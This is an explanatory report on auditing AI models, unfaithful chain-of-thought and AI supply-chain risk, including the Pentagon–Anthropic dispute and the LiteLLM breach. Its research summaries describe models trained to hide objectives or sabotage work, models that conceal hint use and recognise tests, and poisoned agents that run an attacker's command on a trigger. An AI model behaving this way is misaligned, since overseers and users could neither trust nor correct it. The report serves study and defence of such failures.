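Researchers can test whether such tools help by planting a fault in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Anthropic researchers did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). They gave a model the hidden objective of pleasing its reward model, the automatic grader that scores answers during training. First they trained it on made-up documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 biases such graders supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, while others were dangerous, such as disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Then they trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why.

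*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four teams investigated the model and three found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data. The fourth could only query the model, much as a customer would, and did not find the objective. The result fits the view that query access isn't enough, but four teams and one model are a small sample. The experiment also can't separate the effect of having the weights from the effect of having the training data.

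Human auditors can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic reran it with AI agents as auditors. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Success depended on interpretability tools and a search of the training data.

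Outside inspectors may never see the training data, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game without it in 2026. AI auditors with a natural language autoencoder won 12–15% of the time, while those with other tools won less than 3%. Even with the autoencoder, at least 85% of attempts failed. The autoencoder also began as a copy of the altered model, so an inspector would need that model's weights to build one. These percentages aren't comparable with the 13% from 2025 because the researchers changed both the AI auditor and the grading.

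*AuditBench* enlarged the experiment to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including flattery, invented citations and a hidden bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the planted behaviour was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format, and it did not read that model's internals.

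Tools that read a model's internals helped with some of the 56 models and not with others. One set of models was quietly hostile to AI regulation. For the version that was easiest to audit, chat alone exposed this in one of 16 runs, compared with eight when learned features were added and 15 with the best query-based tools. On the hardest group of models, average success was 22.2%, and most tools did worse than plain chat. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often neglected a useful tool, followed a misleading one or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence, so access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a finding.

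Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. Within two hours, a human researcher working with an AI auditor had classified all five correctly. The AI auditor's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence was lost when it summarised some 2,100 transcripts per audit run. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. In Taylor and colleagues' game, the auditors faced an opposing team that was trying to mislead them, and they classified most of the models wrongly and accused some harmless ones.

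All of these experiments use planted faults, which may be easier or harder to find than faults that arise by accident. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted the same quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models by seven different training methods. They adjusted the training so that the models with a given quirk displayed it about equally often. How well the interpretability tools worked still varied greatly with the training method, and quirks planted in more realistic ways were often harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. Success rates on real models could easily be lower than the published ones.

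### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. It is much easier to read than activations, though developers often hide the full text from customers, partly so that competitors can't train on it. The model generates this text just as it generates the answer, and the text may leave out what determined the answer.

Researchers usually use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning shows what led to its answer. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises 2025 experiments in which reasoning models often disclosed using the hint less than 20% of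 the time.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a case in which researchers compared a model's written reasoning with its internal activity. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The written reasoning looked like an ordinary calculation with a mistake in it, but the internal activity showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

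The most recent results are better for some tasks. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeated and extended earlier tests on eleven models, using hints that took work to decode, such as a multiplication or a logic puzzle. When a model needed to write out the steps to use the hint, its reasoning stayed informative. Unless told to conceal something, the models also tended to write out the steps even when they didn't need them. This is compatible with the low figures from 2025, because a model can copy an answer that is already in the prompt without working anything out.

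The newest models need to write out less of their reasoning. On 3 December, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, fewer dangerous tasks will require a model to write out its reasoning. The legal scholar Christoph Winter argues in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that developers shouldn't make models more capable in ways that make their reasoning harder to monitor.

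Developers can train models to be more forthcoming, with mixed results. *CRoS* (2026) trained a model with a reward meant to make its written reasoning a more faithful account of how it reached its answers. In one test, the model worked out the correct answer to a number puzzle, noted that a hint in the prompt's metadata gave a different one, and then gave the hint's wrong answer. The training had made the error easier to spot but had not prevented it. Probes offer another check. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites research in which probes run after the reasoning was complete predicted whether a model had used a hint better than a second model that read all of the reasoning.

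Written reasoning is therefore most useful when it contains something incriminating. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Nobody can repeat the events of July to test this claim, but it is plausible because agents write down a lot during a long attack. A clean transcript is weaker evidence, because the hint experiments produced many clean transcripts from models that had followed the hint.

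### "If we can see inside, we can know it is safe"

Supporters of internal transparency sometimes argue that if we can see inside a model, we can know whether it is safe. This argument requires five premises to be true.

It assumes that the people who need to look inside the model can do so. A developer's own staff often can, but METR could not in July, and hospitals and regulators rarely can. Law or contract could give them access, so this is the easiest premise to make true.

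The tools also have to describe the model correctly. They do find real causes, as the rabbit experiment showed, but they make mistakes without warning. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) studied models that answer questions about another model's activations, and gives an example in which one reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, cut the number of false claims substantially by rewarding true ones in a short final stage of training. When they applied the reward throughout training, the readings became vague. They were also able to reward only the claims that someone can check against the prompt, whereas the claims that matter most to an inspector are about the model's reasoning.

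Relying on inspection also assumes that it would cover everything dangerous. A natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads, so running it on every token of a long transcript is impractical. Reading only a sample can miss important signs. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, they read 50 random points in each response, and these readings showed suspicion that it was being tested less often than the model's written text did. Some researchers have also moved away from trying to understand a whole model. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from full reverse-engineering to more practical problems in 2025, and Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic.

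An inspector's findings must also hold when the model isn't being inspected, but models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading developers did better than its predecessors. Anthropic's readings showed signs of test recognition in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding and on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to give an assessment for this reason. It also cites evidence that behaviour changes little when a model remarks that it is being tested.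 Test recognition is therefore a reason to doubt a good result, but it is far from proof that the result is false.

Even without test recognition, a model's behaviour in use can be hard to predict. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study in which several interpretability tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. An inspector may correctly explain why the translator mistranslated one prescription and still be unable to predict how it will translate the next.

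Finally, the argument leaves out the larger systems that models are part of, which can be unsafe even when the model has no dangerous tendencies. If the hospital's software attaches a perfect translation to the wrong patient's record, inspecting the model won't reveal the error. In the contractor's security tests described in August, a misconfigured test environment let agents reach outside systems, and an inspector could have found that fault without looking inside a model.

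The argument therefore fails at present, mostly because the premises about coverage and behaviour in use are hard to establish. The opposite inference is much easier to defend, because an inspector who confirms one serious fault has shown that the model is unsafe for the use in question, even if she understands nothing else about it.

### What an inspector could report today

A responsible report would describe specific faults, the conditions in which they appeared and the access the inspector had. For the hospital translator, it might say that she submitted 5,000 prescriptions and found "once" left in English in 12 of them, and that all 12 errors disappeared when she removed the hospital's instruction to keep medical terms in English. That would be strong evidence that the instruction caused the errors, because she changed nothing else. If she had only a reading of the model's activations,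 she should call the cause a hypothesis.

She could also report that she had looked for hidden objectives and found none, as long as she stated how often her method finds them when they exist. Suppose she initially puts the chance that the model has one at 10%. Her method finds hidden objectives 58% of the time, like the best tool in *AuditBench*, and never raises a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the chance falls to (0.10 × 0.42) ÷ (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90), or about 4.5%. With a method that succeeds 13% of the time, it falls only to about 9%. Both results are optimistic, because real methods raise false alarms and the success rates come from planted faults.

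The report should also state whether the model showed signs of recognising the tests, which version she examined, and whether the product on sale uses the same version, instructions and tools. An auditor could then assess these findings against a set standard. Neither she nor the auditor could honestly certify that the model has no hidden objectives or is safe for every use customers might find for it.

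## What counts as a supply-chain risk

Supply-chain risk is risk from data, models, software, services or suppliers that the user of an AI system does not control. An inspector who examines the hospital's translator sees one version of one model. Other companies and people supplied the model's training data, the software that runs it and the records system it connects to, and some of them can change their part without telling the hospital. The meaning of "supply-chain risk" became a legal question in 2026, when the Pentagon applied the term to Anthropic and two federal courts reached opposite results.

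### The layers of an AI system

The table follows the translator from its raw material to its updates.

| Layer | What it supplies to the translator | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Web pages, licensed medical texts and the hospital's own documents | A source changes, or someone plants false text in it |
| Data workers and their agencies | Ratings and corrected translations | Vague instructions or careless work teach the model bad habits |
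| Base model | A developer's general-purpose model | Its faults pass to every product built on it |
| Modified versions | A copy with extra training on prescriptions, compressed to run on cheaper hardware | The changes weaken safeguards or make the model less accurate |
| Software libraries | Open-source code that loads, runs and connects the model | An attacker slips malicious code into a package |
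| Cloud and chips | Rented servers, processors and the software that drives them | An outage stops the translator, or a new driver slightly changes its output |
| Connected tools | The patient-records system and a drug database | A tool returns wrong data or gives the model more access than it needs |
| Updates | New versions of everything above | The translator gets worse without showing an error |

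Buyers probably know least about the data workers. Developers often hire them through agencies, and the hospital is unlikely to learn who they were or what instructions they had. The quality of the ratings depends on both, and on how the agency settles disagreements.

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured the software layers. They chose 48 open-source projects that companies are known to use and that together fill every role from collecting data to serving answers. Those projects list 4,664 packages as dependencies, and these packages have dependencies of their own. The total is 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. For every line that an operator chooses directly, dependencies add nearly four more.

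The 48 projects are an illustration, since no company has to run all of them. The count covers only software that standard tools can list. It leaves out the datasets, the data workers and the earlier models each model was built from, all of which are harder to trace.

### Why AI is harder to trace than ordinary software

An outsider can often check an ordinary program by compiling the published source code and comparing the result with the file that the company distributes. If the two match bit for bit, nobody added anything along the way. The outsider can compare the files using their hashes, which are short digital fingerprints.

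This check doesn't work for a trained model, because two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines produce different weights. One reason is that computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. In a common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Processors that work in parallel don't always add in the same order, and the small differences build up over millions of training steps. A hash can still confirm that the hospital received the file the developer published, but not that the developer used the training data it described or that no intruder interfered with the training.

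A model's behaviour also depends on the parts around it, often in undocumented ways. Suppose the hospital's supplier improves the translator's medical Spanish with an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a base model. The adapter works properly only with the exact base model the supplier trained it for. If the base model changes, the translator will probably keep running but translate worse, whereas mismatched parts in ordinary software usually cause an error message.

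Cesarano and Monperrus cite a case in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell in three months from 84% to 51%, about the same as guessing on a yes-or-no question. A business that had built a product on the earlier version could restore its own old instructions and filters, but not a model the developer no longer offered.

A model can also have several ancestors. Developers make new models by training small ones to imitate larger ones, or by averaging the weights of existing models. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. Developers had used the dataset to train the image generator Stable Diffusion and many other models. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible, but nobody could list them all, because no software had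 recorded which models descended from the dataset.

### Tampering, dependence and retained control

People use "supply-chain risk" for at least three problems. Tampering means someone secretly alters a component. In early 2026, for example, attackers published a version of LiteLLM (a package that connects software to AI models) that stole passwords and keys. Dependence means too many users rely on one supplier, so its failure or withdrawal harms all of them even if everyone involved is honest. Retained control means a supplier keeps a power over the product that the buyer cannot check, such as the power to change how a model behaves.

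Tampering, dependence and retained control need different remedies. Scanning files for malicious code can catch some tampering but doesn't reduce dependence. A second supplier reduces dependence, though an attacker might tamper with its product too. A buyer can guard against a supplier's retained control by insisting on a copy the supplier cannot reach, or by testing every new version before using it. The Pentagon had already done both when it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

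### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use for the Pentagon banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how these bans led to the dispute. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

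On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that the Pentagon had other suppliers and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. The first, from 2010, defines the risk as the chance that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" instead of an adversary. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, in California and Washington, D.C.

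The Pentagon's official reasons came from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had also been negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with backdoors (hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present).

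### The California ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation under the 2010 law was illegal. Neither side disputed the main evidence about Anthropic's control over Claude. Once a copy was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic couldn't change it, switch it off or see what users asked it. The weights stayed fixed, so the model couldn't drift. Anthropic could only offer a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers would test before anyone used it. The two bans were only promises in a contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

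The government's argument changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and the government then argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. That is technically possible, and the hidden-objective experiments suggest that testers could miss it. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. It argued that Anthropic differed from other developers because its hostile public statements had made it impossible to trust.

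Lin decided this wasn't enough. She read the 2010 law as a measure against covert sabotage, and thought a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps, such as explaining to Congress which milder measures it had considered. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it.

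Some of the Pentagon's actions were hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. At the February meeting, Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without restrictions. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Lin's ruling allowed the Pentagon to stop buying from Anthropic through ordinary means.

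### The D.C. Circuit ruling

In April, a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case under the 2018 law. The panel acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply-chain risk under that law, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

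On 25 September the panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, describes the majority's reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use posed a risk that the law covers. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas.

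The majority worried that Claude might be unreliable when the military needed it, whether or not Anthropic meant any harm. It rejected the free-speech claim because the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. It also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. The majority wrote that it was for the president and the Secretary of War to decide how to balance the competing risks.

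Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she did not consider a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" the kind of risk the law covers. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing she had seen no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Rao had described the model at the same hearing as "a fundamental black box".

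The central question is whether a limit that the supplier openly declares can be a supply-chain risk. One practical argument for the majority's view is that a commander whose system will not carry out an order is no better off for having been warned honestly. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a similar case against Lin's decision, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the government in Washington. The opposing argument is that a buyer can read a declared limit and choose another supplier. It can't do this when the supplier conceals the limit, which is why it might need special powers against sabotage.

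The two contract bans are a poor example of retained control, because the Pentagon could read them. Claude's built-in refusals are a better example, since no set of tests can reveal every request a model will refuse. Anthropic's power to shape the next version is also hard to check. However, any company that supplies the Pentagon with a closed model has both powers, even if it accepts the Pentagon's terms. Singling out Anthropic therefore requires predicting how it would use them. Its open refusal is good evidence that it might refuse again, which is a sound reason to choose another supplier, but it's weak evidence of secret sabotage. A court could still find that the 2018 law covers open refusals.

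Anthropic responded to the September ruling by pointing out that another federal court had already found the parallel designation unlawful. On 13 October it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

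The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Chinese models with downloadable weights

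Anthropic is an American company that keeps its models' weights secret. Many Chinese developers publish theirs, so an American business that uses their models has a foreign supplier but can keep its own copy of the weights. Having a copy affects the three risks differently.

Where a model runs can matter as much as where it comes from. Running a downloaded copy removes most of the supplier's control. If a hospital ran a Chinese model on its own servers, the developer couldn't alter it, switch it off or read its prescriptions. The Pentagon had much the same protection with Claude. A hospital that rented the same Chinese model from its developer over the internet would have none of that protection.

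Downloading the model also makes the hospital less dependent on the developer, because its copy would keep working if the developer went out of business or stopped serving American customers. But the hospital would still need somebody to supply better versions. Once its staff had built instructions, adapters and tests around the model, replacing it could also take a lot of work, as it could with an American model.

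Tampering remains a risk. A developer, or an intruder in its systems, could train a backdoor into a model before publishing it, and every downloaded copy would contain it. Other people can also tamper with the files. In February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face containing malicious code that could run on any computer that loaded them. Keeping a model offline limits what a backdoor can do, but some uses make this difficult. A coding agent needs access to files and tools, and it could write a security flaw into a company's product without contacting the model's developer.

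Businesses have reasons besides price to use these models. A business that holds the weights can keep its customers' data in-house and decide when to change versions. It can also hire an inspector and give her full access to the model, which sellers of closed models rarely allow. She might still miss a backdoor. She would probably also know little about how the developer trained the model, because developers that publish their weights, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, may disclose little else.

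How much this matters depends on the use. A backdoor poses little risk to a hotel that translates its menus offline, but a large one to a power company that gives a coding agent access to its control software. Banning Chinese models from such control systems would match the risk better than banning them from all government work, which could also stop a contractor from using one offline to sort public documents. American open models would ease worries about Chinese government influence, but buyers couldn't verify their training by rebuilding them either.

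## Tampered data, models and software, and how to trace them

Attackers can tamper with any layer of an AI system. In experiments, researchers have changed how small models behave by planting a few hundred documents in their training data. Real attackers have targeted the software layer. In 2026 they twice inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a package that connects software to AI models. The March attack led to a breach at Mercor, a company that supplied training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

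### What planted documents can do

Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The attacker usually wants a backdoor, because a model that misbehaves only when a trigger is present will pass ordinary tests.

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute found that poisoning a language model takes a near-constant number of documents, regardless of how much data the model trains on. Researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual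 numbers in the weights). They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to meaningless text. If the attack worked, the model wrote normally until the phrase appeared and then produced gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion that the largest models trained on. If the attack had required 0.1% of that training data, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of that length.

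The team found the same pattern in later training. They trained one of Meta's Llama models to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the number of clean ones increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The poisoned model did about as well as a clean one on standard tests, so a buyer who ran those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

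The figure of 250 comes from a limited test. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is more a nuisance than a danger, and the largest commercial models have far more than the 13 billion parameters of the biggest model tested. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the further training that turns a model into a product. In one of their experiments, more training on clean text slowly weakened it. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any material into the training data, because someone who could guarantee that one web page would get in could make that page longer.

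Two studies from 2026 address some of these gaps. Earlier work on planting text in pretraining data had concentrated on well-known sources such as Wikipedia. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could also use public discussion pages, and built a method for estimating how much planted text survives developers' filtering.

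In the other study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous backdoor would survive later training on clean data. They trained small models on partly poisoned text, then turned them into agents in three stages using only clean data. The backdoor survived all three stages. When the trigger appeared, the agents tried to run a command that would give an attacker control of the user's computer. With an ordinary-looking trigger, such as a folder name containing a particular company's name, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. Within this range, larger models were more vulnerable. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command.

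That attack took far more planted text than the gibberish one, roughly 500,000 short documents, or 0.1% of the training data. With 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger that had worked less well from the start, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. That result came from a single training run, and the model had only 4 billion parameters. Together, the two studies make backdoors in commercial models plausible, but they don't establish how many documents a dangerous backdoor would need.

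Hu and colleagues doubt that filtering can catch everything, because their most effective documents were ordinary prose. They suggest checking an agent's actions before they take effect, for instance by limiting its permissions or having a person approve risky commands. This can stop a harmful command even if nobody knows the backdoor exists.

### Traits that pass between models

Training data can also carry traits that nobody planted. Developers often train one model, the student, on data generated by another, the teacher. The student can pick up habits of the teacher's that are unrelated to that data, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the original experiments, in which a teacher passed on its preference for one animal through data that no longer contained any reference to the animal, such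 as lists of numbers.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to training with adapters, such as the one the hospital's supplier added to the translator. In one test, the share of a student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from about 9% to 50% when the questions came with the same opening instructions as the training examples, but only to 13% without them. The effect disappeared when they retrained all of the model's weights.

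Tang and colleagues did find it after retraining all the weights. Their model was much smaller and had no chat training, which may explain the disagreement. They also found it between different models, but it was usually weak. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every comparison model, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two started from different weights and saw their training data in a different order, 19% of students did, and the median gain among them was less than one percentage point.

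Reading training data is a poor defence against tampering. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, trained student models on a teacher model's paraphrases of ordinary sentences. This raised the students' preference for the teacher's favourite animal by up to 19 points, even when the sentences expressed dislike of that animal. Such a preference is harmless, but Gisler and colleagues mention earlier work in which misaligned behaviour also passed between models. If a hospital's supplier trained a translation model on text from another model, the most useful safeguard would be a record of which model wrote the text.

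### The LiteLLM and Mercor breach

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their code each time they built a new version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), say three weaknesses let the attackers in. The build system downloaded Trivy without specifying a known version, so it ran a compromised copy. All the build steps shared one environment, which let the scanner read secrets meant for other steps. Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

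On 24 March 2026 the attackers used the credentials to upload two altered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. They did not change LiteLLM's public source code. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched for passwords, access keys and cloud credentials, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that LiteLLM didn't own. The added code in version 1.82.8 ran every time Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM, according to an advisory that Schneier quotes in *Python Supply-Chain Compromise* (2026).

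Accounts differ on how long the packages were available and how often they were downloaded. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites an analysis that counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. Download counts don't measure the number of victims, because automated systems may download the same package many times a day. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed it between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems, which covers even the longest estimate.

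The bad versions reached so many computers because a lot of software automatically installs the newest version of a package. PyPI estimates that people and programs normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. That would be about 258,000 times in 2 hours 32 minutes, so 119,000 bad downloads suggest that 46% of installations took the newest version. Customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made server image were unaffected because it specified exact versions.

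Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data. At the start of April it confirmed a security incident linked to LiteLLM, saying that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected and that outside specialists were investigating (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). It didn't confirm what, if anything, had been taken.

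Most of the detail about the stolen data comes from Lapsus$, an extortion gang. Nolan reports that the gang claimed to have up to four terabytes, including source code and database records. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reports a claim of hundreds of gigabytes. The gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. If genuine, the samples show that the gang had some of Mercor's data, but not how much it had or how it got the data. Researchers attribute the LiteLLM attack to a different group, TeamPCP, which is thought to have begun working with Lapsus$. Reports that the breach exposed AI developers' datasets and details of their secret projects were also unconfirmed.

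Mercor's customers responded before the facts were certain. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with the company, that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, and that there is a class action affecting more than 40,000 people. Benzinga reports that OpenAI kept its Mercor projects running and said its users' data was unaffected, but was checking whether the breach had exposed its own datasets. Rivals would like to see a developer's datasets because they can reveal which skills it is paying experts to teach its models. The breach also drew attention to allegations against Delve, LiteLLM's compliance firm.

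The effects were still emerging months later. In August the security company Corgea (2026) relayed an estimate that the bad versions had exposed about 434,000 automated build systems at more than 2,500 organisations. Exposure means the malicious code could have reached a system's secrets, not necessarily that anyone used them.

LiteLLM was compromised again on 21 October, when its own release system published a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that had been in a public code repository since May and led to the theft of three access tokens. In March the attackers had bypassed the release system, and this difference determines which of the tracing tools could have helped.

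### A risk analysis for a bank's assistant

A buyer can't inspect every software package and dataset behind its AI system, but it can work out which failures would hurt it most. Suppose a regional bank has an assistant that answers customers' questions, looks up balances and freezes lost cards. The assistant runs on a general-purpose model that the bank rents from a developer.

The bank's staff start by listing the components: the model, the package that connects it to the bank's software, the help documents it draws on, the account-records system and the cloud service. For each, they note who supplies it, what it can access and, as far as they can find out, who that supplier relies on.

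Next the staff look for the components whose failure would spread furthest. An error in a help document affects the questions it answers, but the connecting package holds the keys to the model, the account records and the cloud service, so a malicious version could expose all three. They also look for suppliers that several components share. A backup model from another developer protects the bank less than it seems to if both developers run their models in the same data centre.

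Probability shows why sharing matters. Suppose five developers each use a separate data supplier, each supplier has a 2% chance of a breach in any year, and the breaches are independent. The chance that all five developers suffer one in the same year is

0.02⁵ = 0.0000000032

or about once in 312 million years. If all five use the same supplier, the chance is 0.02, or once in 50 years.

Whether five developers share a supplier or use separate ones, the average number affected is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 a year. Sharing makes a year with no breach more likely, because the chance of at least one breach is 2% with a shared supplier and 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, with separate ones. But a breach at the shared supplier exposes all five developers at once, so customers can't switch to an unaffected one. The tiny chance of all five separate suppliers being breached in the same year also assumes that they are independent.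 If all five had installed LiteLLM, one bad version could have breached them together.

The staff then estimate how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. The figures here are invented.

| Failure | Chance in a year | Harm | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A help document gives the wrong fee | 50% | £20,000 | £10,000 |
| The rented model is unavailable for a day | 80% | £10,000 | £8,000 |
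| The connecting package is malicious | 2% | £5 million | £100,000 |
| The model contains a backdoor | 0.01% to 1% | £20 million | £2,000 to £200,000 |

The common failures are the cheap ones. The range for the backdoor is wide because nobody has a reliable estimate of how often commercial models contain one. A single number from the middle of that range would hide the bank's uncertainty.

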